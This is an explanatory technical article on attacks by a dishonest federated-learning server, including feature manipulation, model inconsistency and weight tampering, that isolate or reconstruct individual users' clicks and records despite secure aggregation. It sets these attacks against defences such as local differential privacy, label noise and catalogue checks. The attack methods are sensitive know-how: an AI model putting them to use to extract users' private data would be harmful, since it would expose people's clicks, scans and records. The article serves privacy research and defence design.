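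Researchers still use this design. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a system for brain recordings that relies on cancelling masks and, in its basic form, assumes that the server follows the protocol.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, distinguish two protections that aggregation is supposed to offer. Aggregation mixes the updates, which makes any one person's data hard to recover. It also hides whose data it is, so a server that learns that somebody clicked on an item can't tell who. Aggregation can mix a lot of data. If 100 users each train a linear ranker with 46 features on four pages of ten results, the server receives 46 numbers that depend on 4,000 clicks.

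But summing users' updates hides little when a weight responds to only one kind of input. Bonawitz and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model where each word has its own weight that changes only if the user has typed that word. If that weight changes in the summed update, at least one user typed the word, and aggregation hides only which user. A server that sets the features can also reserve weights for a person instead of a word.

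### Giving one user her own features

In the attack Pham and colleagues describe, the server chooses a block of features. It sets every feature outside the block to zero for the target, and every feature inside the block to zero for everyone else. It can also fill the target's block with random numbers, as in the search-ranking attack. Every phone then trains as usual.

The paper's example has six features, with the last three reserved for the target. To calculate the summed gradient, suppose each user sees one item, the model is linear with squared loss, and all the weights start at zero. Each user's gradient is then −2 times the item's features if she clicks, and zero if she doesn't. The clicks in this table are invented.

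| User | Features | Clicked? | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other user 1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) | yes | (−0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0, 0, 0) |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | yes | (0, 0, 0, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2) |
| Other user 2 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) | no | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (−0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2) |

The last three numbers in the sum come from the target alone. They show that she clicked, because they would all be zero if she hadn't. The first three show that one of the other two users clicked, but aggregation still hides which one.

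The masks still hide everything except the sum, as secure aggregation intends. But the server has arranged for one part of the sum to contain a single person's update. Adding more users doesn't hide that update, because they contribute only zeros to that part. If the phones return new weights instead of gradients, the sum also includes a copy of the starting weights from each phone, which the server can subtract.

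After isolating the target's part of the sum, the server still has to infer her clicks from it. A block of three features in a linear model can separate at most three unrestricted values, so the limits on reconstruction from a single user's update still apply and depend on the size of the block.

### Weights that still mix users

How completely the server can isolate the target depends on the model and the loss. The limits below follow from the equations, and no published experiment has measured them.

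The server fully separates only the weights attached directly to features, as when each query has its own features. The other users still have non-zero features outside the block, so their training also changes the weights in later layers and the biases (numbers the model adds regardless of the features). The sum mixes these changes with the target's.

This limits the server only slightly. A network with 46 features and 16 hidden units has 736 first-layer weights but only 16 output weights and 17 biases. If the server reserves half the features for the target, it isolates 368 weights and can ignore the mixed ones when it searches for her clicks. It can still simulate her training fully, because her phone starts from weights the server knows and receives no updates from other users during the round.

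The server can do better with a ranker that trains on pairs of results. The update from each pair is proportional to ∇f_k − ∇f_l, the difference between the gradients of the two results' scores with respect to the weights. If two results have identical features, this difference is zero for every weight in the model, including the biases and later layers. So if the server gives everyone but the target all-zero features, the other phones produce no update, and the sum is the target's complete update. Copying one real document's features to every result on the other users' pages would have the same effect.

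Under a pointwise loss, which scores each item separately, all-zero features may still produce an update. A linear model with a bias gives all these items the same score, and its bias moves up or down depending on how many the user clicked on. In a neural network, hidden biases can keep units active, so the output weights change too and only the first-layer weights stay isolated. Without biases, all-zero items produce no update under this loss either in a linear model or a standard ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs.

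Isolating one user would also be harder in image ranking, because the server can only steer features towards zero by altering pixels. Each other user would still contribute a small amount to the summed update, and a thousand such contributions could add up to more than the target's signal.

Film recommenders already have separate weights for each film, so the server might not need to alter any features. If only the target's phone trains on a certain film in a round, the summed change to that film's embedding comes entirely from her phone. The server could try to arrange this by offering the film only to her, although other phones might still pick it at random as an example of a film their users didn't click. Pham and colleagues didn't test this.

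### Targeting several users

The server can attack several users in the same round by giving each one a separate block of features, but targeting more users makes each block smaller. A linear ranker that learns from pairs needs about nine features for each target who trains on one page of ten results. The 136 features in MSLR would be enough for 15 such targets, and the 46 in MQ2007 for five. If each target trains on four pages, MSLR has enough for only three targets and MQ2007 for one.

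A server could use smaller blocks if it only ranked the likely clicks instead of solving for all of them. A neural network may also allow smaller blocks because it has several weights for each feature. But with more than one target, the later layers mix the targets' updates, even under a pairwise loss. Pham and colleagues expect smaller blocks to weaken the attack but report no results.

The alternative is to attack one user per round, which takes 1,000 rounds to cover 1,000 users. This also disrupts training. When the server sees updates separately, it can discard those from the users it attacked and train on the rest. With secure aggregation, it has to alter everyone's features to expose one person. Pham and colleagues say it would therefore have to discard the whole round or give it much less weight.

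### Noise from the other users

Phones can add random noise to their updates before masking them. The other users' noise then stays in the sum even when their gradients are zero. If each of n phones adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the server receives

g + N(0, nσ²)

where g is the target's gradient and the second term is random noise with variance nσ². Its standard deviation is √n·σ, so a round with 1,000 phones has ten times as much noise as a round with ten, while the target's signal stays the same size. Honest training suffers much less, because the phones' useful gradients also add up.

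Pham and colleagues simulated this on MQ2007 with four queries per user and informational clicks. They set all the other users' gradients to zero. These are the mean AUCs for a linear ranker, where a smaller epsilon means that each phone adds more noise:

| Users in the round | No noise | Epsilon 700 | Epsilon 500 | Epsilon 300 | Epsilon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
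| 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A neural network with 16 hidden units gave results within 0.02 of these.

The perfect scores without noise follow from the setup, because if the other users contribute exactly zero, a group of 1,000 produces the same sum as a group of ten. Four queries is also the easiest search setting on this dataset. With 16 queries, the same attack on a linear ranker reached only 0.82 even when the server saw the user's update on its own, so it can't be expected to reach 1.00 under aggregation.

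The noisy results show that a large group can still protect the target, but the protection comes from the other phones' noise rather than from mixing her clicks with theirs. An epsilon of 700 is very weak protection for a single phone, but by the formula Pham and colleagues used to set the noise, 1,000 phones adding that much noise give their sum an epsilon of about 6. This guarantee doesn't depend on the other users' gradients, so it holds even when the server forces those gradients to zero. A larger group should be better protected, and Bonawitz and colleagues mention 10,000 users as plausible for one round.

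The server can weaken this protection by filling the round with fake users who add no noise. If 990 of the 1,000 participants were fake, only ten real phones would add noise to the sum, and the AUC at an epsilon of 700 would be 0.79 instead of 0.54. The 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues guards against fake users by having people register cryptographic keys on a public board, but this only works if the server can't register fake users too.

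Noise also doesn't restore the second protection aggregation was supposed to offer, which is hiding whose data the server has learned about. Pasquini and colleagues point out that anything the server learns from the sum still belongs to a known person, because nobody else's data affected it.

### Sending different models to different users

Pasquini and colleagues isolated one user by changing the model instead of the items, an attack they call model inconsistency. The server sends the target the real model and everyone else a model that can't learn.

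The attack works on networks with ReLU units. When a unit's input is zero or negative, its weights get a zero gradient. The server can force this for any data by setting a layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or below. It sends this altered model to everyone except the target. Those users then return a zero gradient for everything but the last layer's bias, because that layer usually has no ReLU after it. For all other parameters, the sum is the target's gradient. The number of users again makes no difference. There are also extensions to other architectures.

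A less conspicuous version blocks only two weights in the other users' models. In the target's model, training changes those two weights only if her data includes a particular picture, or occasionally a similar one. The server could tell with about 99% accuracy whether the picture was in a batch of up to 128. The two weights reveal information about one person even after everyone's updates are summed, as a reserved block of features does.

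A check that everyone received the same model would expose this attack, but it wouldn't catch feature manipulation, which can leave the model unchanged. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends such a check, and Pasquini and colleagues propose building it into the masks. Each pair of phones would compute its masks from a shared secret and the model each phone received. If the models differed, the masks wouldn't cancel and the server would get a meaningless sum.

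The same fix is harder to apply to items. Even an honest search engine sends different results to different people, so masks that depended on the results would fail to cancel.

### Revealing which item a user fetched

Private information retrieval lets a user fetch an item from a server without revealing which one she wanted. The simplest method is to download the whole catalogue. Cryptographic methods avoid sending that much data, but the server usually has to process every item for each request, because skipping an item would show that the user hadn't asked for it.

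If the user's phone then trains on the item, the update can reveal which item the retrieval protocol hid. Pham and colleagues suggest that the server reserve one feature for a target item and set that feature to zero for every other item. If the weight attached to the feature changes, the phone must have trained on the target item.

For example, suppose a linear model uses squared loss, the reserved feature is 1 for a film about an illness, and that feature's weight starts at 0.5. All the other weights are zero, so the film's score is 0.5. If the user fetches the film and clicks on it, the gradient for the reserved weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. If she fetches it but doesn't click, the gradient is 1. If she never fetches it, the gradient is 0. The gradient therefore reveals to the server whether she fetched the film and, if she did, whether she clicked on it.

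If the starting weight were zero, a fetched film that she didn't click on would leave a gradient of zero, just like a film she had never fetched. A pairwise ranker would also produce a gradient of zero if she clicked on all the results or none. So a change in the reserved weight proves that the phone trained on the item, but the phone could have trained on it without changing the weight.

The server may not need to reserve a feature when a phone trains a linear model on a single item, because the gradient is then a multiple of that item's feature vector. If the gradient is nonzero and no two items in the catalogue have proportional features, the server can identify the item by comparing the gradient's direction with each item's features. Reserved features are more useful when the phone trains on several items at once.

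The 2023 version of the paper by Pham and colleagues adds that the server has to know whose update it is reading. Secure aggregation would hide this, but the server could get around it by answering the other users from a copy of the catalogue in which the reserved feature is zero for every item. Private retrieval hides which item a user chose from a catalogue, but doesn't by itself guarantee that everyone has the same catalogue. Pham and colleagues argued for the attack on private retrieval in both versions of the paper but never tested it. They note that noise on the update would make the signal from a reserved feature unreliable.

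## Defences: added noise, item checks and smaller updates

A phone can limit what the server learns by adding enough random noise to its update, whatever features the server chose. It can also check the items for signs of tampering or send back less information, but neither is guaranteed to protect the data. In tests by Pham and colleagues, noise weakened the attack in every setting where the attack had worked, but it also made search results worse. At one noise level, ranking quality fell by 5% for a linear model and 23% for a neural network.

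### What local differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a message can depend on private data. In its central form, a trusted party collects everyone's data and adds noise before releasing anything. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that in federated learning, this form covers the models the server releases but offers no privacy from the server. Local differential privacy covers the message each user sends, so the user's phone has to add the noise before sending it.

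Let M be the phone's randomised procedure for turning clicks into a message. For any two lists of clicks y and y′, and any set S of possible messages, the guarantee is

P[M(y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how many times as likely a message can be under one list of clicks as under another, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. At an epsilon of 1, the message can be at most about 2.7 times as likely. At 100, the limit is about 10⁴³ times, so the guarantee offers almost no privacy.

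The Gaussian mechanism achieves this in two steps. The phone first clips its update, which means scaling it down to length C if it is longer. Then it adds normally distributed noise to every entry. The noise has to suit the sensitivity Δ, the greatest possible distance between two updates the phone might send. Two clipped updates can at worst point in opposite directions, so Δ is 2C. For an epsilon of up to 1, the standard formula for the noise is

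σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Pham and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸, which makes σ about 6.1Δ at an epsilon of 1. They used a more exact formula for larger epsilons.

Clipping makes the guarantee hold even when the server manipulates the features. Without it, the server could scale up the features to make the update much larger than the noise. If the phone clips, every update stays within length C whatever the features are, and no later calculation by the server can undo the protection. TensorFlow's *TFF의 차등 프라이버시*, a Korean edition of its privacy tutorial, gives the same order for the central form, where each device clips its update before sending it and the noise is added afterwards.

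### Whether the experiments enforced the limit

Pham and colleagues write that they "set" the sensitivity to 0.1 for recommendation, 0.5 for search ranking and 0.05 for image ranking. They don't mention clipping the updates in their paper or in the instructions released with the code. If the simulated phones didn't clip, these values are assumptions and the epsilons only indicate how much noise was added.

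The assumed distance of 0.5 between updates looks too low for search ranking. By the rough estimate used earlier for MSLR, a single click on a page of ten results moves a linear ranker's weights by about 1.4. A page without clicks doesn't move them, so the two updates are nearly three times as far apart as assumed. At that distance, the noise labelled epsilon 100 gives an actual epsilon of about 500. Real results on the same page resemble one another, which would shorten the distance, but a user who clicks on three results would lengthen it.

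Replacing the features with small random numbers cuts the weights' movement per page to about 0.14. A user who clicks once on each of 48 pages would still move the weights by about 1, twice the assumed limit.

The measured attack scores remain valid for the noise that Pham and colleagues actually added, but they can't be used to estimate what a system with a properly enforced epsilon of 100 would leak.

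### How much noise weakened the attack

These are the mean AUCs. The search-ranking rows are for linear rankers and informational clicks, and the picture rows are for a network with 8 hidden units and one picture per feature.

| Setting | Epsilon 1 | 20 | 100 | 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Steam games | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
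| MQ2007, original features | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| MQ2007, random features | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| MSLR, original features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MSLR, random features | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18, unaltered pictures | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, steered pictures | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The paper gives 16 queries for both search datasets, but the MSLR score without noise matches the paper's results for 48 queries, so the MSLR row probably describes that harder setting.

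At an epsilon of 1, the attack does no better than guessing in any setting. At an epsilon of 500, which Pham and colleagues call a typical budget in research and applications, it still works well on games and moderately well on films and MQ2007. Feature manipulation keeps some of its advantage in search ranking, but manipulating the pictures gains almost nothing once the phone adds noise. Pham and colleagues say that manipulation doesn't overcome the noise. Manipulation scores higher in search ranking because the attack barely works there without it.

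A server that adjusted the size of its random features to the noise might beat these scores. Pham and colleagues don't report resizing them when the phones add noise. If the phones don't clip, larger features would strengthen the signal, but in a pairwise ranker they would also make the search for the clicks harder.

### Reading one click instead of hundreds

Noise may protect a single click less than an AUC of 0.52 at an epsilon of 20 suggests. That result comes from a server that tries to recover hundreds of clicks from one noisy update, so each click gets only a small share of the signal. A server that targets one click can set the features so that the whole update carries information about that click.

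Suppose a ranker learns from pairs of results and all its weights start at zero. The server gives one target result a large feature vector v and sets every other result's features to zero. The update points along v if the user clicks only on the target, and in the opposite direction if the user clicks only on some other result. Clipping shortens both updates to length C but leaves them 2C apart, the largest possible distance between two clipped updates. If the two cases are equally likely, the server will guess correctly which one occurred with probability Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

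| Epsilon | Noise in each weight, if Δ is 0.5 | Correct guesses about the isolated click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.17 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.052 | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.019 | over 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that the phone clips correctly. Even then, an epsilon of 20 permits this much leakage, and feature manipulation lets the server choose which click to expose. Pham and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

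Even with an epsilon of 1, the protection weakens if the phone trains on the same click repeatedly. After 100 rounds with fresh noise each time, the server could average the updates and guess correctly about 79% of the time.

It may therefore be better to base the noise on what a determined attacker could learn. In *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) derive tight bounds on an attacker's advantage for any differentially private method and any prior knowledge. A designer can choose an acceptable risk and use these bounds to work out how much noise to add.

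### What the noise costs

Pham and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when a model puts the most relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. In the usual version, a document with relevance grade r contributes 2ʳ − 1, divided by log₂(position + 1). NDCG@10 divides the total by the highest total any order could achieve, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a query has one document of grade 2, worth 3 points, and one of grade 1, worth 1 point. A model that puts the grade 1 document first and the grade 2 document third gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 points. The best order gets 3 + 0.63 = 3.63 points, so the model's score is 2.5/3.63 = 0.69.

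The quality test trained rankers on MSLR in a single pass, with one query per user and 100 users per round. These are averages over ten runs:

| Epsilon | Linear, informational | Linear, navigational | Neural, informational | Neural, navigational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.225 | 0.223 | 0.227 |
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.226 | 0.243 |
| 100 | 0.298 | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.256 |
| 500 | 0.301 | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.263 |
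| No noise | 0.315 | 0.328 | 0.282 | 0.291 |

At an epsilon of 1, all four scores are close to 0.225, which is probably about what a ranker with random weights would get. With informational clicks and an epsilon of 100, the linear ranker keeps about 80% of the gain over that baseline that it makes without noise. At an epsilon of 20, it keeps 60%. With the same clicks, the neural ranker keeps only about 5% of its gain even at 500. It scores 0.282 without noise, 0.218 at an epsilon of 100 and 0.223 at 1, so raising epsilon from 1 to 100 doesn't improve its score. With navigational clicks, the neural ranker keeps more of its gain, nearly 60% at 500 and just under half at 100.

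The number of weights explains part of the gap between the two models. The phone adds noise of the same scale to every weight, and the network has about 2,200 weights while the linear ranker has 136. The network's noise vector is therefore about four times as long, but sensitivity doesn't increase with the size of the network.

It is also somewhat unclear which model produced the neural network figures. They are the same in the 2023 and 2025 versions of the paper, but the 2023 version describes a network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, while the 2025 version describes one hidden layer of 16 units.

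Pham and colleagues conclude that local noise greatly reduces quality, and that practical systems often need an epsilon above 10. Their results support this for the neural ranker. For the linear ranker, an epsilon of 100 lowers quality by about 5% and reduces the MSLR attack's score from 0.80 to 0.58. An epsilon of 20, which is still in the range they call practical, lowers quality by 10 or 11% and keeps every attack they tested at 0.56 or below.

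However, the paired numbers describe different phones. Users in the quality test trained on one query each, while those in the attack test trained on many. More queries would give each update more useful signal for the same noise, at least until clipping limited that signal.

The test also used small groups. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a round of 10,000 phones would have a tenth of the noise of a round of 100. A large service might therefore lose much less quality than the table shows. If it also used secure aggregation, each phone could add less noise, though the limits already described would apply if the server filled the round with fake users.

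### Adding noise to the clicks alone

Since the server already knows the features, a phone could limit its protection to the clicks, which are the labels. *Differential Privacy*, in the documentation for the federated learning framework Flower, lists adding noise to the labels as one option, alongside adding it to the gradients or the model's output. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) defines a local version in which each label goes through a randomiser before training starts.

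The simplest randomiser flips each click with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at an epsilon of 1. The phone then trains on the altered clicks and can send its update without further noise. A server that manipulates the features and recovers every training label still gets only the altered clicks. Its AUC would be 0.73 at an epsilon of 1, and 0.95 at 3. The phone doesn't have to clip anything, because it adds the noise to the data before the features can have any effect.

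The drawback is that clicks are rare. If a user clicks on one of ten results, flipping at an epsilon of 1 leaves an average of 0.73 real clicks and adds 2.4 false ones. An epsilon of 3 leaves 0.95 real clicks and adds only 0.43 false ones, but gives much weaker protection.

Epsilon here also applies to each click separately, so it can't be compared directly with an epsilon for the whole update. Suppose a user clicked on either all of 20 films about an illness or none of them. At an epsilon of 1, the server would see about 15 clicks in the first case and 5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2. It could easily tell the two cases apart without knowing which individual clicks were real.

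A privacy guarantee for labels also has to hold for whatever features the server picks. If the guarantee assumed natural or typical features, the server could get around it by choosing unusual ones. The definition in *Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy* (2025), a paper on models of survival times, requires the privacy inequality to hold for all possible features and takes earlier messages into account.

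*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* criticises label-only privacy because its privacy budget doesn't cover the features. If the features are a patient's health records, the guarantee protects only a small part of what needs protecting. The objection is weaker when the server supplied the features itself, unless the phone adds private features of its own or private retrieval is supposed to hide which items the user fetched.

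### Comparing items between users

Pham and colleagues suggest that phones could try to catch the manipulation before they train by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if any part of an item's data changes. If two phones have different hashes for the same film, the server has sent them different descriptions of it.

Comparing the item features that different users receive would catch the attack on secure aggregation, which has to give the target different features from everyone else. It wouldn't catch a server that sends all users the same random numbers, which is enough to attack updates the server sees individually. Users also see different items, so they would need a way to find the ones they share without revealing to one another what they saw.

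A public catalogue would avoid some of this. The server could publish a fixed hash of every item's features, and each phone could check its items against the list without contacting other users. Outsiders could then inspect the catalogue for strange values. The idea suits films better than search results, because many search features depend on the query. For example, a fixed catalogue cannot list how often a user's words appear in a document before the user types them.

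### Looking for zeros and random numbers

A phone can easily detect features that are zero or have the same value for every item, but data the server hasn't manipulated can contain zeros too. For example, if no query word appears in any title, the feature that counts title matches is correctly zero for the whole page. A phone that rejected every such page would lose useful training data.

Random numbers are harder to recognise. A phone could measure how random the values look, but Pham and colleagues point out that a server could disguise the noise by blending it with the real features. They doubt that any set of checks could cover every possible manipulation and kind of data. They don't report how much, if at all, blending weakens the attack. A server that only rescaled its features would pass both tests.

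Checking features against the items would be a stronger defence. A phone that has a document's title can count the query words in it and compare the result with the number the server sent. Random values would fail this check at once. The phone can't check features based on data it doesn't have, such as a score computed from links across the web, so the server could concentrate its changes on those features. The attack did poorly when the server controlled only some of the MSLR features, which suggests that this restriction would hamper it, at least in its present form.

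### Inspecting the gradients

Manipulated features might also be detectable from the gradients. Pham and colleagues compared gradients from ordinary and manipulated features using t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. The two groups looked noticeably different for a neural ranker on MSLR, but there was no obvious difference for image ranking with ResNet18.

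The MSLR result may be due to the size of the random features, which were about a tenth as large as the real ones. This changes the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A server could hide the difference in size by choosing larger random numbers, perhaps making the attack somewhat less effective.

Detection is also harder for a phone than for the researchers, who had many gradients of both kinds and knew which were which. A phone has only its own update and no clean copy for comparison. But t-SNE can fail to show differences that a trained classifier would find, so the image result doesn't prove that detection is impossible.

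### Watching for a drop in quality

Giving many users random features should make the shared model worse, because it learns nothing useful from them. Pham and colleagues tested this with a linear ranker trained on MSLR with 100 users. When 20 to 40 of the users received random features, NDCG@10 on clean test data fell by only about 5 to 10%.

Noise at an epsilon of 20 to 100 causes about the same loss in the linear ranker, so an outsider who noticed the loss could easily blame a privacy setting or a poor batch of data. The server can also avoid most of the loss by attacking few users, or by discarding the attacked users' updates if it sees each update separately.

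The attacked users might notice more, because they will get badly ordered pages if their phones rank results with the same random features they train on. The test measured the shared model, not what these users would see. A server could avoid this by ordering the page itself and using the altered features only for training.

### Sending back less

Another defence is gradient pruning, in which the phone sets the smallest entries of its update to zero before sending it. When Pham and colleagues tried this in the 2023 version of the paper, the phone had to remove more than 90% of the entries before the attack did little better than guessing. Pruning keeps the largest entries, which tend to carry the strongest signals about the clicks.

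FOLtR-ES, a ranking method that Eugene Kharitonov published in 2019, goes much further. Each phone tries a randomly altered copy of the ranker and reports a single number, which measures how well that copy ranked the results the user clicked on. The server, which also has to know how each copy was altered, moves the shared weights towards the alterations that scored well.

Pham and colleagues say that their attack wouldn't work properly here, because such scores usually don't change smoothly with the clicks. But the server can still work out a short list of clicks from one exact score. Suppose the score uses NDCG's discounts, adding 1 for a click on the first result, 0.63 for the second and 0.50 for the third. The eight possible sets of clicks all give different totals, so a score of 1.13 can only mean that the user clicked on the second and third results. For a page of ten results, the server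 could calculate all 1,024 totals and look for a match, without searching by small adjustments.

Averaging the score over many pages, or rounding it, would make this harder. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a privacy guarantee still requires noise. A single number may need less noise than a full update. Pham and colleagues also note that the privacy mechanism in FOLtR-ES satisfies local differential privacy. However, the mechanism weakens learning, and FPDGD ranked results significantly better in the comparison described earlier.

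Advertising systems have tried another way of sending less data. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), which presents a dataset for designing private ad systems, describes a Chrome service that reports the share of clicks among all ads whose features fall in a chosen group. The service adds noise to each share, and a model can learn from these group totals without receiving individual clicks. Without the noise, hiding individual clicks would give little protection if the company could choose enough overlapping groups, because the totals would be the same kind of subset counts that Dinur and Nissim used to reconstruct a database.

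### Attacking one's own update

Before sending an update, a phone could run the attack on it to check whether the attack recovers the user's clicks. If it does, Pham and colleagues suggest that the phone could withhold the update or add more noise. They warn that a failed attack is weak evidence that the update is safe, because the server may have a better attack. A phone that relied on the weaker of the two searches against federated collaborative filtering would have approved very revealing updates. The test also uses computing power and battery.

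Acting on the result can also leak information. If a phone withholds an update only when its clicks are easy to recover, the server learns something about them from the missing update. Redrawing the noise until the attack fails has a similar effect because the noise then depends on the clicks, so the original privacy guarantee no longer applies.

A phone could avoid this by testing the items with made-up clicks. It would train on those clicks, attack the resulting update and decide whether the features are too revealing, all without using the real clicks. For a linear model, it could skip the attack and calculate the expected reconstruction error directly from the features. Either test would also flag some items the server hadn't tampered with, because natural features can leak clicks too.

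### Removing the central server

In some designs, no central server receives the updates. Phones in a gossip network pass model weights or gradients directly to one another. In a hierarchical system, groups of phones report to a leader, which may change over time. Pham and colleagues consider both designs promising because their attack depends on one party that controls the items and sees the updates.

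Most such designs assume that the other phones follow the rules. An attacker could add many fake phones to the network and wait for real ones to send them updates. Hiding who sent each update would help, but anonymous communication adds to the already higher network load of these designs, and researchers have found ways to identify its users.

Someone still has to supply the items, so a film service or search engine that no longer collects updates can keep choosing the features. It would need only a few fake phones in the right places to receive the updates too.

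## Comparison cases: changing the model weights, and choosing the public data

When hospitals train a shared model on their own patients' scans, they supply the inputs, so the server can't alter them. It can still alter the model it sends out, and some altered models make the hospitals send updates that reveal individual training records almost intact. In federated distillation, the server receives predictions on public data instead of gradients, and it chooses that data. Comparing these two cases of a dishonest or curious server with feature manipulation shows how much reconstruction depends on what the server already knows.

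### How a gradient can contain a training record

In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the input values and adds a bias. A ReLU unit is active if this total is positive. If a unit is active for an input x, its weight gradient is γx, where γ is its bias gradient, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly.

For a batch of inputs, the gradients add up over the inputs that activate the unit:

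weight gradient = Σ γⱼxⱼ, bias gradient = Σ γⱼ

The linear ranker's gradient was also a weighted sum of inputs, but there the server knew the inputs and solved for the coefficients, each of which depended on one click. Here the server knows neither the inputs nor the coefficients.

Suppose two made-up patient records, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3), both activate a unit, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.25. The weight gradient is (0.25, 0.525) and the bias gradient is 0.75. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.33, 0.70), a blend that matches neither patient. If only the first record activated the unit, the gradients would be (0.1, 0.45) and 0.5, and the same division would give that patient's record exactly.

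Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, altered the weights so that each unit would probably be active for only one input in a batch. They made about half of each unit's weights positive and the other half negative and somewhat larger in magnitude. Since the input values lie between 0 and 1, a typical input gives a negative total and leaves the unit inactive. The attack perfectly recovered more than half the ImageNet pictures and more than 65% of the film reviews in batches of 100. The server needed a small sample of similar data to set the weights.

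Boenisch and colleagues also found that networks starting with a fully connected layer leak some records without any tampering, because a few units happen to be active for only one input. Altering the weights makes this happen much more often.

### Finding records between two cuts

A unit's weights and bias define a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the inputs that activate the unit and those that leave it off. The unit can therefore isolate a record only if a hyperplane can separate that record from all the others. With one feature, only the records with the smallest and largest values can be isolated. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proves for several kinds of random data that, with a fixed number of features, the share of records that can be isolated this way falls towards zero as the batch grows.

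Their attack avoids this limit by using two parallel cuts. In the example, if the server's first bias setting activates the unit only for the first patient and a higher setting activates it for both, subtracting one pair of gradients from the other leaves (0.15, 0.075) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives (0.6, 0.3), the second patient's record.

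The server doesn't know where the records lie, so it has to search for them. If two settings give the same gradients, no record lies between them. If the gradients differ, the server tries settings in between until each gap contains one record. With 1,000 units, it can test 1,000 settings per round. The subtraction works only if each record keeps the same coefficient throughout, so the server also sets the last layer to make the model's predictions almost the same for every input.

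On ImageNet, the attack recovered every picture after 10 rounds at all batch sizes tested. Diana and colleagues also tested it on 4,096 records of smartphone motion readings, each with 561 features. With 1,000 units, it recovered 0.15% of the records after one round, 32% after five, 71% after 10 and 99.98% after 50. The method of Boenisch and colleagues recovered 2.2% after 50 rounds.

The attack therefore depends on one user taking part many times with the same data. Diana and colleagues assume that the server chooses the participants, which makes repeated participation easier to arrange. They also assume that each user returns a single gradient computed on all her data. If users took several training steps, the server could set a very small step size so that the cuts barely moved, but how to attack training on several batches remains unsolved. They argue that secure aggregation would hide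 which user a record belonged to but would not prevent its recovery, and that noise added by the user is the only robust defence they know of.

### Recovering pictures without changing the architecture

Image models usually have convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, before any fully connected layer. Dividing the gradients then gives the processed values that entered the fully connected layer, not the picture. Some earlier attacks inserted an extra layer at the front of the model, but *ARES* keeps the architecture unchanged and works backwards from the processed values to the picture.

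The method relies on photographs compressing well. Like JPEG, it describes a picture as a combination of simple wave patterns, most of which contribute almost nothing. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes later layers pass values on largely unchanged. It then recovers the processed values and, among the pictures that could have produced them, searches for the one with the fewest significant wave patterns. The method assumes that users normalise their inputs, which lets the server choose biases that spread the pictures in a batch across the units.

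*ARES* needs only one round. The tests used small four-layer networks and measured picture quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio. These are the averages for ImageNet:

| Pictures in the batch | *ARES* | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 104.9 dB | 19.1 dB |
| 64 | 90.7 dB | 19.0 dB |
| 256 | 41.6 dB | 14.9 dB |

For a single picture, 41.6 decibels means a typical error of about 2 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. But this figure is an average of scores on a logarithmic scale. A batch in which a third of the pictures scored 100 decibels and the rest scored 12, which is unrecognisable, would have about the same average. So the result for 256 pictures doesn't show that a typical picture was clear.

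Noise reduced the quality of the recovered pictures considerably, to an average of about 20 decibels at an epsilon of 10 and a batch of 32. The attack also worked when users trained for several passes before sending an update, but that test used batches of only eight pictures of skin lesions. It also recovered pictures under secure aggregation by sending different models to different users, with an average of 53.7 decibels for ten users and 320 pictures in total.

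### Whether users can spot an altered model

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that these attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. Their case is strongest for attacks that add a layer. If the user's copy of the model lacks that layer, the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow either report an error or ignore its weights, so the attack fails even if the user never checks for it.

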